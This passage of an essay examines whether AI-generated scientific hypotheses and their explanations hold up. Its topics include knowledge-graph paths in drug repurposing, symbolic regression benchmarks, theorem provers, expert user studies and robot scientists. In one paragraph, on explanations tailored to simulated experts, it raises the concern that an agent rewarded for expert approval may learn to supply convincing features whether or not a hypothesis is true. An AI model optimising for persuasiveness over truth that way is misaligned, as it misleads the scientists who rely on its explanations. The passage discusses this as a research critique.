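They have the same form as Swanson's argument, and many cardiologists found the conclusion convincing. Pfizer tested torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients and stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than on the comparison treatment. Torcetrapib had raised HDL by about 72%, but it also raised blood pressure, so the trial alone could not show whether raising HDL was useless. A later drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL with almost no effect on blood pressure and did not prevent heart attacks either.

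The second link, that people with low HDL have more heart attacks, was an association. If it were causal, changing HDL would change the number of heart attacks, and testing that takes an intervention. A mechanism also describes what acts on what along the way. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) defines a mechanism as something that couples entities with the transformation that acts on them, such as a biochemical pathway or a neural circuit. Someone can describe a mechanism in detail even when the benefit it is meant to explain does not exist.

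Associations don't chain together reliably, and for correlations there is an exact limit. If A and B have correlation r and B and C have correlation s, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = s = 0.6, which would count as strong in most of medicine, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. A and C may therefore be negatively correlated even though each is positively correlated with B. Their correlation is guaranteed to be positive only when r² + s² exceeds 1, which for equal correlations means each is above about 0.71.

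Causal links can also fail to chain if they hold in different places. Suppose a drug activates an enzyme in liver cells, the enzyme breaks down a harmful protein in neurons, and that protein builds up in a brain disease. Three sound experiments could establish the three links. If the drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain, it will still do nothing for the patient. A rule can prevent this mistake by including the type of cell, c:

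may treat(X, D) ← activates(X, E, c) ∧ breaks down(E, Q, c) ∧ builds up in(Q, D, c)

Here c would have to be both "liver cell" and "neuron", so the rule does not apply. But the rule would also exclude real mechanisms that cross tissues, such as muscle responding to insulin released by the pancreas. To include these, the graph would need another link showing that a substance travels from one tissue to the other in sufficient amounts.

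A chain of true causal links can suggest the wrong direction of effect even when every link occurs in the same patient. Nifedipine widens the blood vessels, which lowers blood pressure. The body responds with a faster heartbeat, which pushes the pressure back up. Each link from nifedipine to a faster heartbeat to higher blood pressure is true, but the drug still lowers blood pressure because the reflex offsets only part of its effect. A reader needs the size of each effect as well as its direction to work this out. Hazra and Anandaram describe the advantage of graph systems as "mechanistic traceability rather than causal certainty", but even certainty about each link would not be enough to predict nifedipine's net effect.

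### What curated mechanisms make it possible to test

DrugMechDB, which served to check the paths from MARS and XAIPath, is an attempt to record mechanisms directly. Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) describe it as a manually curated collection covering 4,583 drug indications (pairs of a drug and a disease it treats), with 32,249 relationships. For the leukaemia drug imatinib, a mechanism in this form would start

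imatinib –decreases activity of→ BCR-ABL

and continue through the uncontrolled growth of white blood cells, which the BCR-ABL protein drives, to chronic myeloid leukaemia.

Researchers can use a collection like this to test whether a system ranks the accepted path above others, and whether a graph can express that path at all. XAIPath's graph usually could not. The entries average about seven relationships each. Some entries branch, so their paths can be shorter than that, but the average still suggests that many accepted mechanisms are too long for an agent limited to three steps.

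A match with DrugMechDB is weak evidence that a system can find mechanisms for new uses of drugs, because the same textbook accounts may be in its graph or training data. It also doesn't show what the system does with a drug that doesn't work. Researchers could test this by adding drug-disease pairs in which the drug is known to fail, matched to the working pairs by how well studied the drug and disease are, and counting how often the system still produces a convincing mechanism.

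A mismatch doesn't always mean that a path is wrong, either. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works. Curators must either leave such a drug out or choose among competing theories. If they choose the wrong one, a system that found the right mechanism could lose marks.

### Searching for equations

When a hypothesis is an equation, a program can calculate a number for every case it covers, such as a blood pressure reading, and compare those numbers with measurements. This isn't possible with a path in a graph. Symbolic regression searches for such an equation when its form is unknown. Ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also tries out different forms, built from operations such as addition, division, powers and logarithms.

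The most established method is genetic programming, as *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains. The program generates random expressions, keeps those that fit best, and produces new ones by swapping parts between them or changing them at random. It repeats this until an expression fits well enough or time runs out. Given the planets' distances from the Sun, d, in units of the Earth's distance, and their periods, T, in years, such a search could arrive at

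T = d · √d

This is Kepler's third law. For Jupiter, at a distance of 5.20, it gives 11.9 years, which is correct.

Language models can now direct the search. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes SRHarness, a Tsinghua University project that gives a model standard tools for analysing data and fitting formulas. SRHarness stores every candidate with the evidence for it and lets the model continue, branch or restart a long search. With a DeepSeek model, it recovered the exact formula in 93.69% of the problems in the LSR-Transform set, compared with 62.16% for the best earlier system.

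LSR-Transform, part of the benchmark in *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), rewrites known equations in less familiar forms because models can recite common ones from memory. When the Tsinghua researchers also removed the scientific background and the meanings of the variables, SRHarness's score dropped to 72.97%. That information had evidently helped with about a fifth of the problems. The lower score is still impressive, because the same DeepSeek model reached only 20.72% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

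### When two laws fit the same data

An equation can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object moving in a circle around a centre. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to the distance, like a spring. If the two pulls are equally strong at the circle's radius, they produce the same motion, and no recording of it, however long or precise, can be used to distinguish them.

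Releasing the object from rest at that radius distinguishes the two laws, because the object then moves through distances from the centre that the circular motion never covered. In units where the radius and the pull there are both 1, the object reaches the centre after 1.11 units of time under gravity and 1.57 under the spring.

Biological data have this problem on a larger scale. *SysBio-SR* (2026) tests symbolic regression on simulations of 198 biological systems from the literature and finds that a model can predict a system's behaviour accurately and still have the wrong mechanism. It provides one training run per system, which may be too little to distinguish between competing mechanisms. The ICML paper *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that this is normal when researchers infer mechanisms from large sets of indirect measurements.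 Many incompatible mechanisms would produce practically the same observations, and language models tend to collapse these possibilities.

Enzymes show how a well-chosen experiment can help. A competitive inhibitor occupies the site where the enzyme would bind its substrate (the molecule it works on), so enough substrate can overcome it. A noncompetitive inhibitor disables the enzyme however much substrate there is. With substrate concentration S, inhibitor concentration I and constants V, K and Kᵢ, the reaction rates are

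competitive: V·S / (K(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S)

noncompetitive: V·S / ((1 + I/Kᵢ)(K + S))

With V = 100, K = 1 and I = Kᵢ, competitive and noncompetitive inhibition give rates of 0.498 and 0.495 at S = 0.01, which few laboratories could tell apart. At S = 100, the rates are 98 and 49.5.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such experiments. Language models propose several mechanisms, and the program chooses the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It refits the candidates to the result and repeats until the budget runs out. The system needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest rival methods. It recovered the exact rate law in 35.1% of 57 simulated enzyme problems, and the exact network of genes that switch each other on and off in 31.1% of 45 others. Its main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now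 very old, so a current model might do much better. But the simulated measurements contained no noise, which made the task easier than real laboratory work.

Current models still struggle when they have to design the whole investigation. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), models build apparatus in a simulated world where some physical laws differ from ours. GPT-6 Astra made a supported discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none. The evidence backed GPT-6 Astra's reports 97.6% of the time, but it had the correct law only 19.0% of the time. One report, for example, established that certain red balls attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, identified the altered laws in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

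### Checking a formula against a theory

AI-Descartes adds an automated theorem prover to symbolic regression (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023, *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*). The system takes measurements and background knowledge written as axioms, finds formulas that fit the data, and then uses the prover to check whether any of them follows from the axioms.

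One of their cases is Langmuir's theory of how a gas sticks to a solid surface. The theory assumes that the surface has a fixed number of sites, N, each of which holds one molecule. At pressure p, molecules land on the empty sites at a rate a·p·(N − q), where q is the number of occupied sites, and leave at a rate b·q. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

a·p·(N − q) = b·q

Solving for q gives

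q = N·a·p / (b + a·p)

Suppose symbolic regression proposes two formulas that fit a few measurements about equally well. One is q = p/(c + k·p), and the other is a power of the pressure, q = c·p^k. Only the first follows from the theory, with c = b/(a·N) and k = 1/N. The second would let q grow without limit even after all the sites were full. Cornelio and colleagues show that such reasoning can identify the right law from few data points. They also applied the system to Kepler's third law and Einstein's formula for how motion slows clocks.

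This is a much stronger check than looking up the links of a path, because the prover tests whether the whole formula follows from the assumptions. The derivation can also explain the formula. Langmuir's curve, for example, levels off because the surface runs out of sites. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists being derivable from more fundamental principles as one sign of a deep equation, along with accurate new predictions and the number of separate laws it unifies.

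But AI-Descartes can only be as good as its axioms, which people have to supply. A correct formula that contradicts a mistaken theory will fail the test, and a field without a precise theory has nothing for the prover to use. Drug repurposing mostly lacks such a theory. Pharmacologists have good equations for how a drug binds to a protein or leaves the bloodstream, but none that use this information to predict whether the drug will improve the memory of a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

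### Finding the mechanism as well as the law

AI-Descartes starts with a theory and checks whether a formula follows from it. The second Tsinghua project, MechBench, gives an agent data and some scientific background, and requires it to find both the law that relates the observable quantities and the hidden mechanism that produces that law. As 机器之心 describes it, the researchers took 16 kinds of problem from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered the textbook mechanisms, so that reciting the usual answer would fail. This produced 512 problems, plus a core set of 80 for closer analysis.

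To score the mechanism, the researchers ask it for internal quantities that the law alone does not determine. They also search for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and remove problems that have one. On the core set, the results were:

| | Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Law recovered | 35.00% | 72.50% |
| Mechanism recovered | 13.75% | 47.50% |
| Mechanism missed although the law was right | 64.29% | 43.10% |

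On 80 problems, the first agent's figures correspond to 28 laws and 11 mechanisms, with both right in ten cases. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, recovered 58 laws and 38 mechanisms, with both right in 33. When it found the law, it was also more likely than the first agent to find the mechanism. It was weaker on the hardest problems, which contain five changes to the textbook mechanism, and found half of the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

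When the researchers gave the GPT-5.6-sol agent the correct law, it recovered the mechanism in 45% of the core problems, more than three times as often as without it. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the law. In the other 55%, it failed to infer the mechanism even from the correct law.

Real research is harder than MechBench partly because the benchmark removes problems with several equally good answers, whereas *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) observes that real datasets rarely identify a unique, fully specified mechanism. Good predictions are not enough in real research either. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which gives agents long research tasks in fields such as plasma physics and ice-shelf flow, the strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored substantially lower for scientific insight.

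### What a proof checker can settle

A mathematical result needs no empirical test once it is proved from the axioms. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. A language model found the proof, and the proof checker Lean certified it.

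Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), which is even. Lean checks each equality and would reject the proof if it gave the sum as 2mn. Once the proof passes, we know the theorem holds for every pair of even numbers, including pairs nobody has written down.

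A knowledge graph of arithmetic might record that 4 + 6 is even and that 2 + 8 is even. A program could look up those facts, but it couldn't settle whether 12 + 30 is even if that entry were missing, and it would treat a mistaken entry as fact. Similarly, the presence or absence of the triple (fish oil, treats, Raynaud's disease) shows only whether somebody recorded the claim.

A valid proof also stays valid however many theorems are added, but a single new fact, such as that the drug doesn't enter the brain, can overturn a biological argument that looked sound.

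People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the intended theorem, since Lean will also certify a proof of a different statement. Certification doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the proof, either. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the argument and understood it.

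In an empirical science, a prover can give this kind of certainty only about what follows from the assumptions. It can prove that Langmuir's formula follows if every site on a surface holds one molecule, but only measurement can show whether a particular piece of charcoal has such sites.

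## Whether explanations improve scientists' judgement

No proof checker can settle whether a drug deserves a trial, so an expert has to judge. The fourth premise in the case for explained hypotheses is that explanations help experts make such judgements. Studies measure three different outcomes: whether experts like an explanation, whether it makes them more confident, and whether it helps them tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Experts can like the explanation of a false hypothesis and become more confident that the hypothesis is true, so a system's explanations are a good reason to trust it more only if they make experts' judgements more accurate.

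### Ratings and preferences

Many evaluations measure only whether people like the explanations. The materials scientist in the battery study, for example, rated how specific and plausible the hypotheses were. In Nunes and colleagues' study, the two graduates rated REx's explanations but did not have to decide whether a drug worked.

*Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita, 2026) describes a larger follow-up. Eleven experts rated explanations from four systems on validity (consistency with established biology), among other criteria. For drug repurposing, REx averaged 4.0 out of 5 on validity, MINERVA 3.1 and PoLo 2.9. The fourth system, which averaged 3.7, was a version of REx without the shared categories that the program adds after the agent finishes walking. The difference between the two versions is small, but it suggests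 that experts may find an explanation more valid because of material that played no part in the prediction.

The researchers then tailored explanations to experts' preferences. A language model turned the experts' written comments into profiles of two imaginary experts. "Elena" wants a detailed mechanism and distrusts coincidental side effects and vague links, while "Leo" wants a short explanation with one clear connection. During training, another language model simulated one of these experts to rate the agent's paths, and the agent received larger rewards for higher-rated paths. Twenty-two new participants, each matched to one profile, compared the tailored explanations with REx's originals for ten hypotheses. The Elena group preferred the tailored version 76.0% of the time and the Leo group 63.3%.

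Elena's standards make scientific sense, given REx's tendency to choose side-effect paths on Hetionet. Leo's profile has less support because it came from only two of the 15 written responses. The tailored explanations also came with text that a language model had written to suit the profile, so participants may have preferred the wording rather than the path. A more general worry is that an agent trained to satisfy experts will learn to supply the features that convince them, including any that do so whether or not a hypothesis is true. Nunes and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants rated and compared explanations but didn't have to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

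### The TxGNN pilot

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy in a pilot study with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each participant judged whether the drug could treat the disease in 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, participants were 46% more accurate (p = 0.0443) and 49% more confident (p = 0.0041) than without them, but took longer to decide. Afterwards, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

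The comparison rests on fewer judgements than the total suggests. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, an earlier paper from the same group, describe what is evidently the same experiment, since the participants match and the results agree to three decimal places. It had four conditions, and each participant judged four predictions in each, which makes 48 judgements per condition. Everyone saw TxGNN's score, and in three of the conditions they also saw an explanation based on GraphMask:

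| Explanation | Right answers | Confidence | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% (26 of 48) | 2.4 | 18 |
| Important neighbours of the drug and the disease | 54.2% (26) | 2.7 | 93 |
| Part of the graph around them | 66.7% (32) | 3.2 | 92 |
| Paths between them | 79.2% (38) | 3.5 | 58 |

The 46% is a relative increase, from 54.2% to 79.2%. But three-quarters of the predictions were correct, so a participant who agreed with every one would have scored 75%, or 36 right answers out of 48. That is only two fewer than participants got with paths. Without explanations, they made 22 mistakes. At most 12 of these could have come from accepting wrong predictions, so at least ten came from rejecting correct ones. Anything that made participants more willing to agree could therefore have raised their scores.

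The totals fit very different effects. Suppose each condition contained 36 judgements of correct predictions and 12 of wrong ones, and that the results without explanations were those in the first row:

| Hypothetical case | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 17 of 36 | 9 of 12 | 26 |
| Paths make people agree more | 36 of 36 | 2 of 12 | 38 |
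| Paths help people discriminate | 27 of 36 | 11 of 12 | 38 |

In the second row, participants accept ten wrong predictions instead of three, yet their accuracy still rises by 46%. In the third row, they accept only one. A laboratory would want the explanations in the third row and should avoid those in the second if false leads are expensive.

The results for the four wrong predictions would show which case is closer to the truth, but neither paper reports them in its main text. Huang and colleagues found that explanations made participants significantly more confident in correct predictions, but this would also happen if explanations made them more confident in all predictions. They write in their discussion that experts could identify "failure points" more effectively with paths than with other displays. The missing results are needed to support that claim, and even they would be thin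 evidence, because each condition had only about 12 judgements of wrong predictions, covering just four drug-disease pairs.

Some evidence suggests that participants did more than agree. Showing the neighbours of the drug and the disease left accuracy at 54.2%, so having an explanation apparently wasn't enough to persuade people. Wang and colleagues saw no blind trust, and all the participants said they consulted their own knowledge first. One remarked that a path from disease to protein to anatomy to another protein to drug "is more like a correlation rather than a causation". This is a good criticism of paths like the one joining Kleefstra syndrome to zolpidem through the prefrontal cortex. But some participants also called a path from disease to protein to drug strong evidence, although such a path doesn't show whether the drug helps or harms.

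The study also shows why stated preferences are a poor substitute for measured accuracy. During the tutorial, one participant called the display of part of the graph "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same participant said the paths gave all the necessary information more directly and the first display was just more visually appealing.

### HypoChainer with experts and students

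HypoChainer supports a longer process, in which scientists develop a hypothesis using a graph neural network's predictions, paths from the graph and a language model. *HypoChainer* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the system with a case study, interviews and a small experiment. In the case study, two drug researchers who had helped set the system's requirements looked for new uses for epilepsy drugs, while one of its developers guided the session.

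They started from a hypothesis about calcium channels, which the language model had drafted from one of the predicted paths. It didn't fit the predictions for Huntington's disease, so they broadened it to cover drugs for movement problems, depression or neurodegeneration that act through "interacting genes or pathways". A great many drugs that act on the brain would fit that description. They later narrowed it again and noticed a path they had overlooked:

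entinostat –decreases activity of→ HDAC1 –interacts with→ histone H4 –associated with→ Huntington's disease

From this, the researchers proposed combining three drugs that relieve symptoms with one that inhibits enzymes such as HDAC1. They said the system had helped them think beyond their first ideas, and the path is specific enough to suggest an experiment. But the case study can't show whether their judgement improved, because it didn't compare their hypothesis with what they would have proposed without the system. They also revised the hypothesis until it matched the system's predictions, so the match is not independent evidence for it.

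Jiang and colleagues gave 12 graduate students 90 minutes to work on haemophilia B, a disease none of them knew about. Success meant finding at least three of five reference predictions while retrieving fewer than 300 predictions in total. The reference predictions had paths that partly matched accepted mechanisms in DrugMechDB. Four of the six students using the full HypoChainer system succeeded, compared with two of the six using a version that relied on a language model alone. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in HypoChainer's favour would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

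Students also rated the full system significantly higher than the simpler version for the logical coherence of the hypotheses, but rated the two about the same for the clarity of the paths. The simpler version lacked both the retrieval system and the view for building hypotheses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the graph's paths. Students only had to find accepted answers, so the experiment was a much better test of whether they recognised good candidates than of whether they rejected bad ones.

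### Explanations and wrong advice

Controlled experiments outside drug research suggest that explanations may not stop people from accepting an AI system's wrong predictions, which researchers call over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. In tasks where people and the AI were about equally good, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without the AI.

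They also point out that when the AI is more accurate than the participants, people can improve their scores simply by trusting it more, so a higher score doesn't show that they understood anything. The TxGNN pilot has this problem, since 75% of the AI's predictions were correct and participants without explanations were right only 54% of the time.

One remedy is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted less of the correct advice. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of good judgement.

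Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked. In one earlier experiment, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. Explanations should help more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

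In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, and so did larger payments for correct answers. Explanations can therefore improve judgement, at least when people can check them easily and have a reason to do so.

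### How cheaply an expert can check a path

Drug repurposing partly fits this description. The task is hard, mistakes are expensive, and testing a hypothesis without reading an explanation may require a long experiment. One cancer researcher told Jiang and colleagues that laboratory work on a single hypothesis takes around six months. A pharmacologist can read a three-link path in seconds and may see at once that it makes no sense, as with the path from acetazolamide to ALS.

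Confirming a path is slow because someone has to read the sources behind each link. REx averages 12 paths per hypothesis. If each path has three links and each link takes five minutes to check, one hypothesis takes three hours. Participants in the TxGNN pilot spent an average of 58 seconds on a prediction with paths, so they were probably comparing the paths with what they already knew. That works best for familiar biology, but the most valuable hypotheses may involve biology the expert doesn't know.

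Experts say that the paths contain too little detail. Five participants told Wang and colleagues that more information about the nodes and links would help them assess explanations more confidently. One said that finding out how a protein was involved in a pathway meant going to the literature. Three sometimes found the differences between the explanations and real biology confusing. For example, a thick line meant that a link mattered to the model's prediction, but a reader could easily mistake it for a strong biological effect. A researcher interviewed for HypoChainer pointed to two genes that the graph labelled as involved in cell differentiation, although their roles were probably quite different. He said that missing details like these made him trust the paths less.

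Even if experts check every link in a knowledge graph path, the conclusion can be wrong, because a chain of true links can end at a drug that harms patients, as torcetrapib's did. This differs from a maze, where a route that crosses no walls and ends at the exit is a solution. It is therefore easier to use a path to reject a hypothesis than to confirm one. Paths should help most if experts use them to look for faults, and they may do harm if experts treat a path without obvious faults as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

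Designers can make explanations easier to check by showing the sentence each link is based on, stating whether the drug raises or lowers its target's activity, and using different symbols for a link's importance to the model and its biological strength. The experts who rated DrugReX's explanations preferred those based on whole sentences to those based on triples.

### Illusions of understanding

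In *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned more broadly that AI tools can lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, because the tools encourage illusions of understanding. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can handle, or that a tool is neutral when its output reflects particular viewpoints from its data and designers.

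Knowledge graphs could encourage all three. A reader may feel that zolpidem's path explains the treatment, although the path doesn't show whether the drug would help or harm. A list of every path in Hetionet looks exhaustive, but it can't include Swanson's path through blood viscosity. And a graph may look like a neutral record even though it is biased towards heavily studied genes.

Messeri and Crockett argue from research on how people think and from the ways scientists propose to use AI, so they don't establish how often graph explanations mislead people. A 2002 experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggests a way to find out. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices work. Most people then lowered their ratings. Researchers could ask pharmacologists to rate their understanding of a path, explain what each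 step does to the next and what result would prove the path wrong, then rate their understanding again. A large drop in their ratings would show that the path had given them a false sense of understanding.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) lists only two papers on helping people understand these networks' explanations, one of them by Wang and colleagues. To test whether explanations help scientists tell right hypotheses from wrong ones or just make them agree with the model more often, a study would need more wrong hypotheses than Wang and colleagues used, but it wouldn't have to be enormous.

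A test of whether explanations improve experts' judgement should use equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, so that agreeing with everything scores only 50%. The drugs and diseases in the two halves should be equally well studied, or experts could do well by favouring familiar names. The answers should come from experiments whose results the experts cannot know. A company with unpublished results could supply them, or researchers could record the experts' judgements now and score them when trial results are published. Known treatments are less suitable because an expert may remember them.

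Each expert would judge hypotheses in four conditions:

- the system's score alone
- the score and the system's real explanation
- the score and a deliberately wrong explanation that looks equally detailed
- the score and the articles behind the real explanation, without the path.

The wrong explanations could use false links, or real links that have no bearing on the disease. If experts accept hypotheses as readily with these as with the real explanations, they are responding to the presence of a plausible story rather than its content. The last condition tests whether the path adds anything to the reading material it leads to.

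The researchers would report how many true and false hypotheses experts accepted in each condition, how confident the experts were, and how much they liked the explanations. Suppose experts accept half of the false hypotheses when they see only the score, and real explanations cut this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study needs about 170 judgements of false hypotheses in each condition. Forty experts who each judged 40 hypotheses, ten per condition and half of them false, would provide 200 per condition. The study would need somewhat more than 170, because judgements by the same expert or about the same drug tend to be similar.

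Explanations would improve experts' judgement if they led experts to accept fewer false hypotheses and about as many true ones. If experts accepted more of both, a laboratory would have to weigh the extra discoveries against the cost of testing the extra false hypotheses. If experts accepted more false hypotheses and no more true ones, the laboratory would do better to hide the explanations from them.

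## Whether explained hypotheses survive experiment

An expert's judgement of a hypothesis only predicts what an experiment will find. The last premise in the case for explained hypotheses is that explanations help scientists choose hypotheses that succeed more often. The weakest evidence for this is that a system ranked a discovery highly before it was made. Agreement with what doctors already prescribe is slightly stronger, followed by laboratory experiments and then randomised trials in patients. There are successes of every kind, but it is hard to tell what the explanations contributed.

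### Predicting later approvals

A time-split test requires no new laboratory work because other people have already done the experiments. TruthHypo is one example. Huang and colleagues ran a much smaller test on TxGNN, using ten FDA drug approvals granted after their graph's cut-off date. TxGNN placed two of the ten drugs in the top 5% of its list for the relevant disease. A random ordering would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The top 5% of TxGNN's 7,957 drugs is nearly 400 drugs, far more than a laboratory could test for one disease.

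Even a much better score would be hard to interpret. The FDA approves a drug only after years of trials, so researchers had probably published the idea behind most of these approvals before the cut-off, and the graph may contain traces of their work. Time-split tests also reward a system for predicting what researchers will choose to study, since a good idea that nobody follows up counts as a wrong answer.

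### What doctors already prescribe

Doctors often prescribe drugs "off-label", for diseases the drugs are not approved to treat. Huang and colleagues used these prescriptions to check TxGNN. They measured how strongly each drug was associated with each disease in the records of 1,272,085 adults in New York's Mount Sinai Health System, which covered 478 diseases and 1,290 drugs.

Their measure is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Suppose 10 in 100 patients with a disease take a drug, compared with 1 in 100 other patients. The odds are 10/90 and 1/99, their ratio is 11, and its natural logarithm is 2.4. A value of 0 would mean that the drug is no more common among patients with the disease than among others. The averages were:

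| Drug-disease pairs | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | 2.92 | 18.5 |
| TxGNN's top new candidate for each disease | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| Average pair | 1.09 | 3.0 |

TxGNN's top candidates are therefore much closer to real treatments than the average drug-disease pair. Huang and colleagues had removed the drugs already linked to each disease, so TxGNN was not simply repeating links from its graph.

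The average drug-disease pair has an odds ratio of 3, although most drugs do nothing for most diseases. Part of the association must therefore come from something other than treatment, probably because people with one illness tend to have others and take more drugs of every kind. A drug for a common complication would then look like a drug for the disease itself. Huang and colleagues also checked whether side effects might make a harmful drug look like a treatment, and found no significant excess among contraindicated pairs. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors avoid those pairs, which could hide an excess.

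An example from Huang and colleagues shows that a high log odds ratio can mean little. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, TxGNN ranked deferasirox first, and the log odds ratio was 5.26, an odds ratio of almost 200. Deferasirox is a drug for removing iron, and the literature Huang and colleagues cite to support it is about iron in the liver. The study included any disease with at least one patient and any drug with at least ten, so the ratio for a rare disease could depend on a few patients.

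Even when doctors prescribe a drug for a disease, it may be the wrong treatment. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave encainide or flecainide to survivors of heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predict death and these drugs suppress them. A randomised trial then found that patients died more often on the drugs than on a placebo. TxGNN's agreement with prescribing shows that it can find ideas doctors consider reasonable. That is useful for a disease with no treatments, but those ideas are not new and may not work. The test also used only TxGNN's scores, so it did not evaluate the explanations.

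### Adam, a robot that tested its own deductions

Laboratory experiments can test a hypothesis that nobody has acted on. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's group built in the 2000s to study baker's yeast, both proposed hypotheses and tested them. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for the missing genes:

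1. A model of yeast metabolism, written in logic, lists the enzymes that have no known gene.
2. A program finds genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and searches yeast for similar sequences. Each match is a hypothesis, such as that the gene YER152C encodes the enzyme with the catalogue number 2.6.1.39.
3. From the hypothesis and the model, the program deduces something observable: yeast without that gene should respond differently when a certain nutrient is added.
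4. Robots grow the altered yeast and ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrient, and software compares the growth curves.

Adam has no neural network, so it isn't neuro-symbolic, but its explanations are better than those of most neuro-symbolic systems. The deduction in the third step connects the hypothesis to a result that could refute it, and Adam recorded the whole process in logic.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The researchers verified three of the 12 by hand. After a detailed search, they found support in the literature for six more, which makes those six more credible but less novel.

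Adam went wrong on one of the 20. It concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, after experiments with 11 nutrients fitted the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase, an enzyme that regulates others, and this could also explain the results. (The gene may do both jobs.) Adam could not consider this explanation because its model did not include kinase regulation. Hetionet has the same kind of gap, since it has no way to represent blood viscosity.

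A success rate of 12 in 20 is impressive, but Sparkes and colleagues don't compare it with the rate for genes chosen by sequence similarity alone, which might be nearly as high. The logic contributed most clearly to the design of the tests.

### Rules, a language model and a robot laboratory

Yeast still offers plenty of work for such robots, since about 880 of its roughly 6,000 possible genes remain uncharacterised, according to *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026). Adam's successor, Eve, began as a drug-screening robot, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King's survey, describes it as driven more by data than by explicit hypotheses. His group's latest system uses Eve's equipment but starts from logical rules again.

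Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, had a program search about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. One pattern picks out strains with low resistance to lithium. A regression then related the patterns to measured amino acid levels and showed that these strains contain less arginine. This suggests that extra arginine should help yeast withstand lithium. The method produced 1,933 such hypotheses. GPT-4o, an old language model by 2026, designed the experiments. Robots carried them out, although people prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates and checked each plan for safety.

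The published table covers nine hypotheses. The added substance changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in three, and had no clear effect in the other three. The system was therefore right about the direction in half of the six cases with a clear effect. Guessing would do as well on average, but six cases are too few to judge the system's accuracy.

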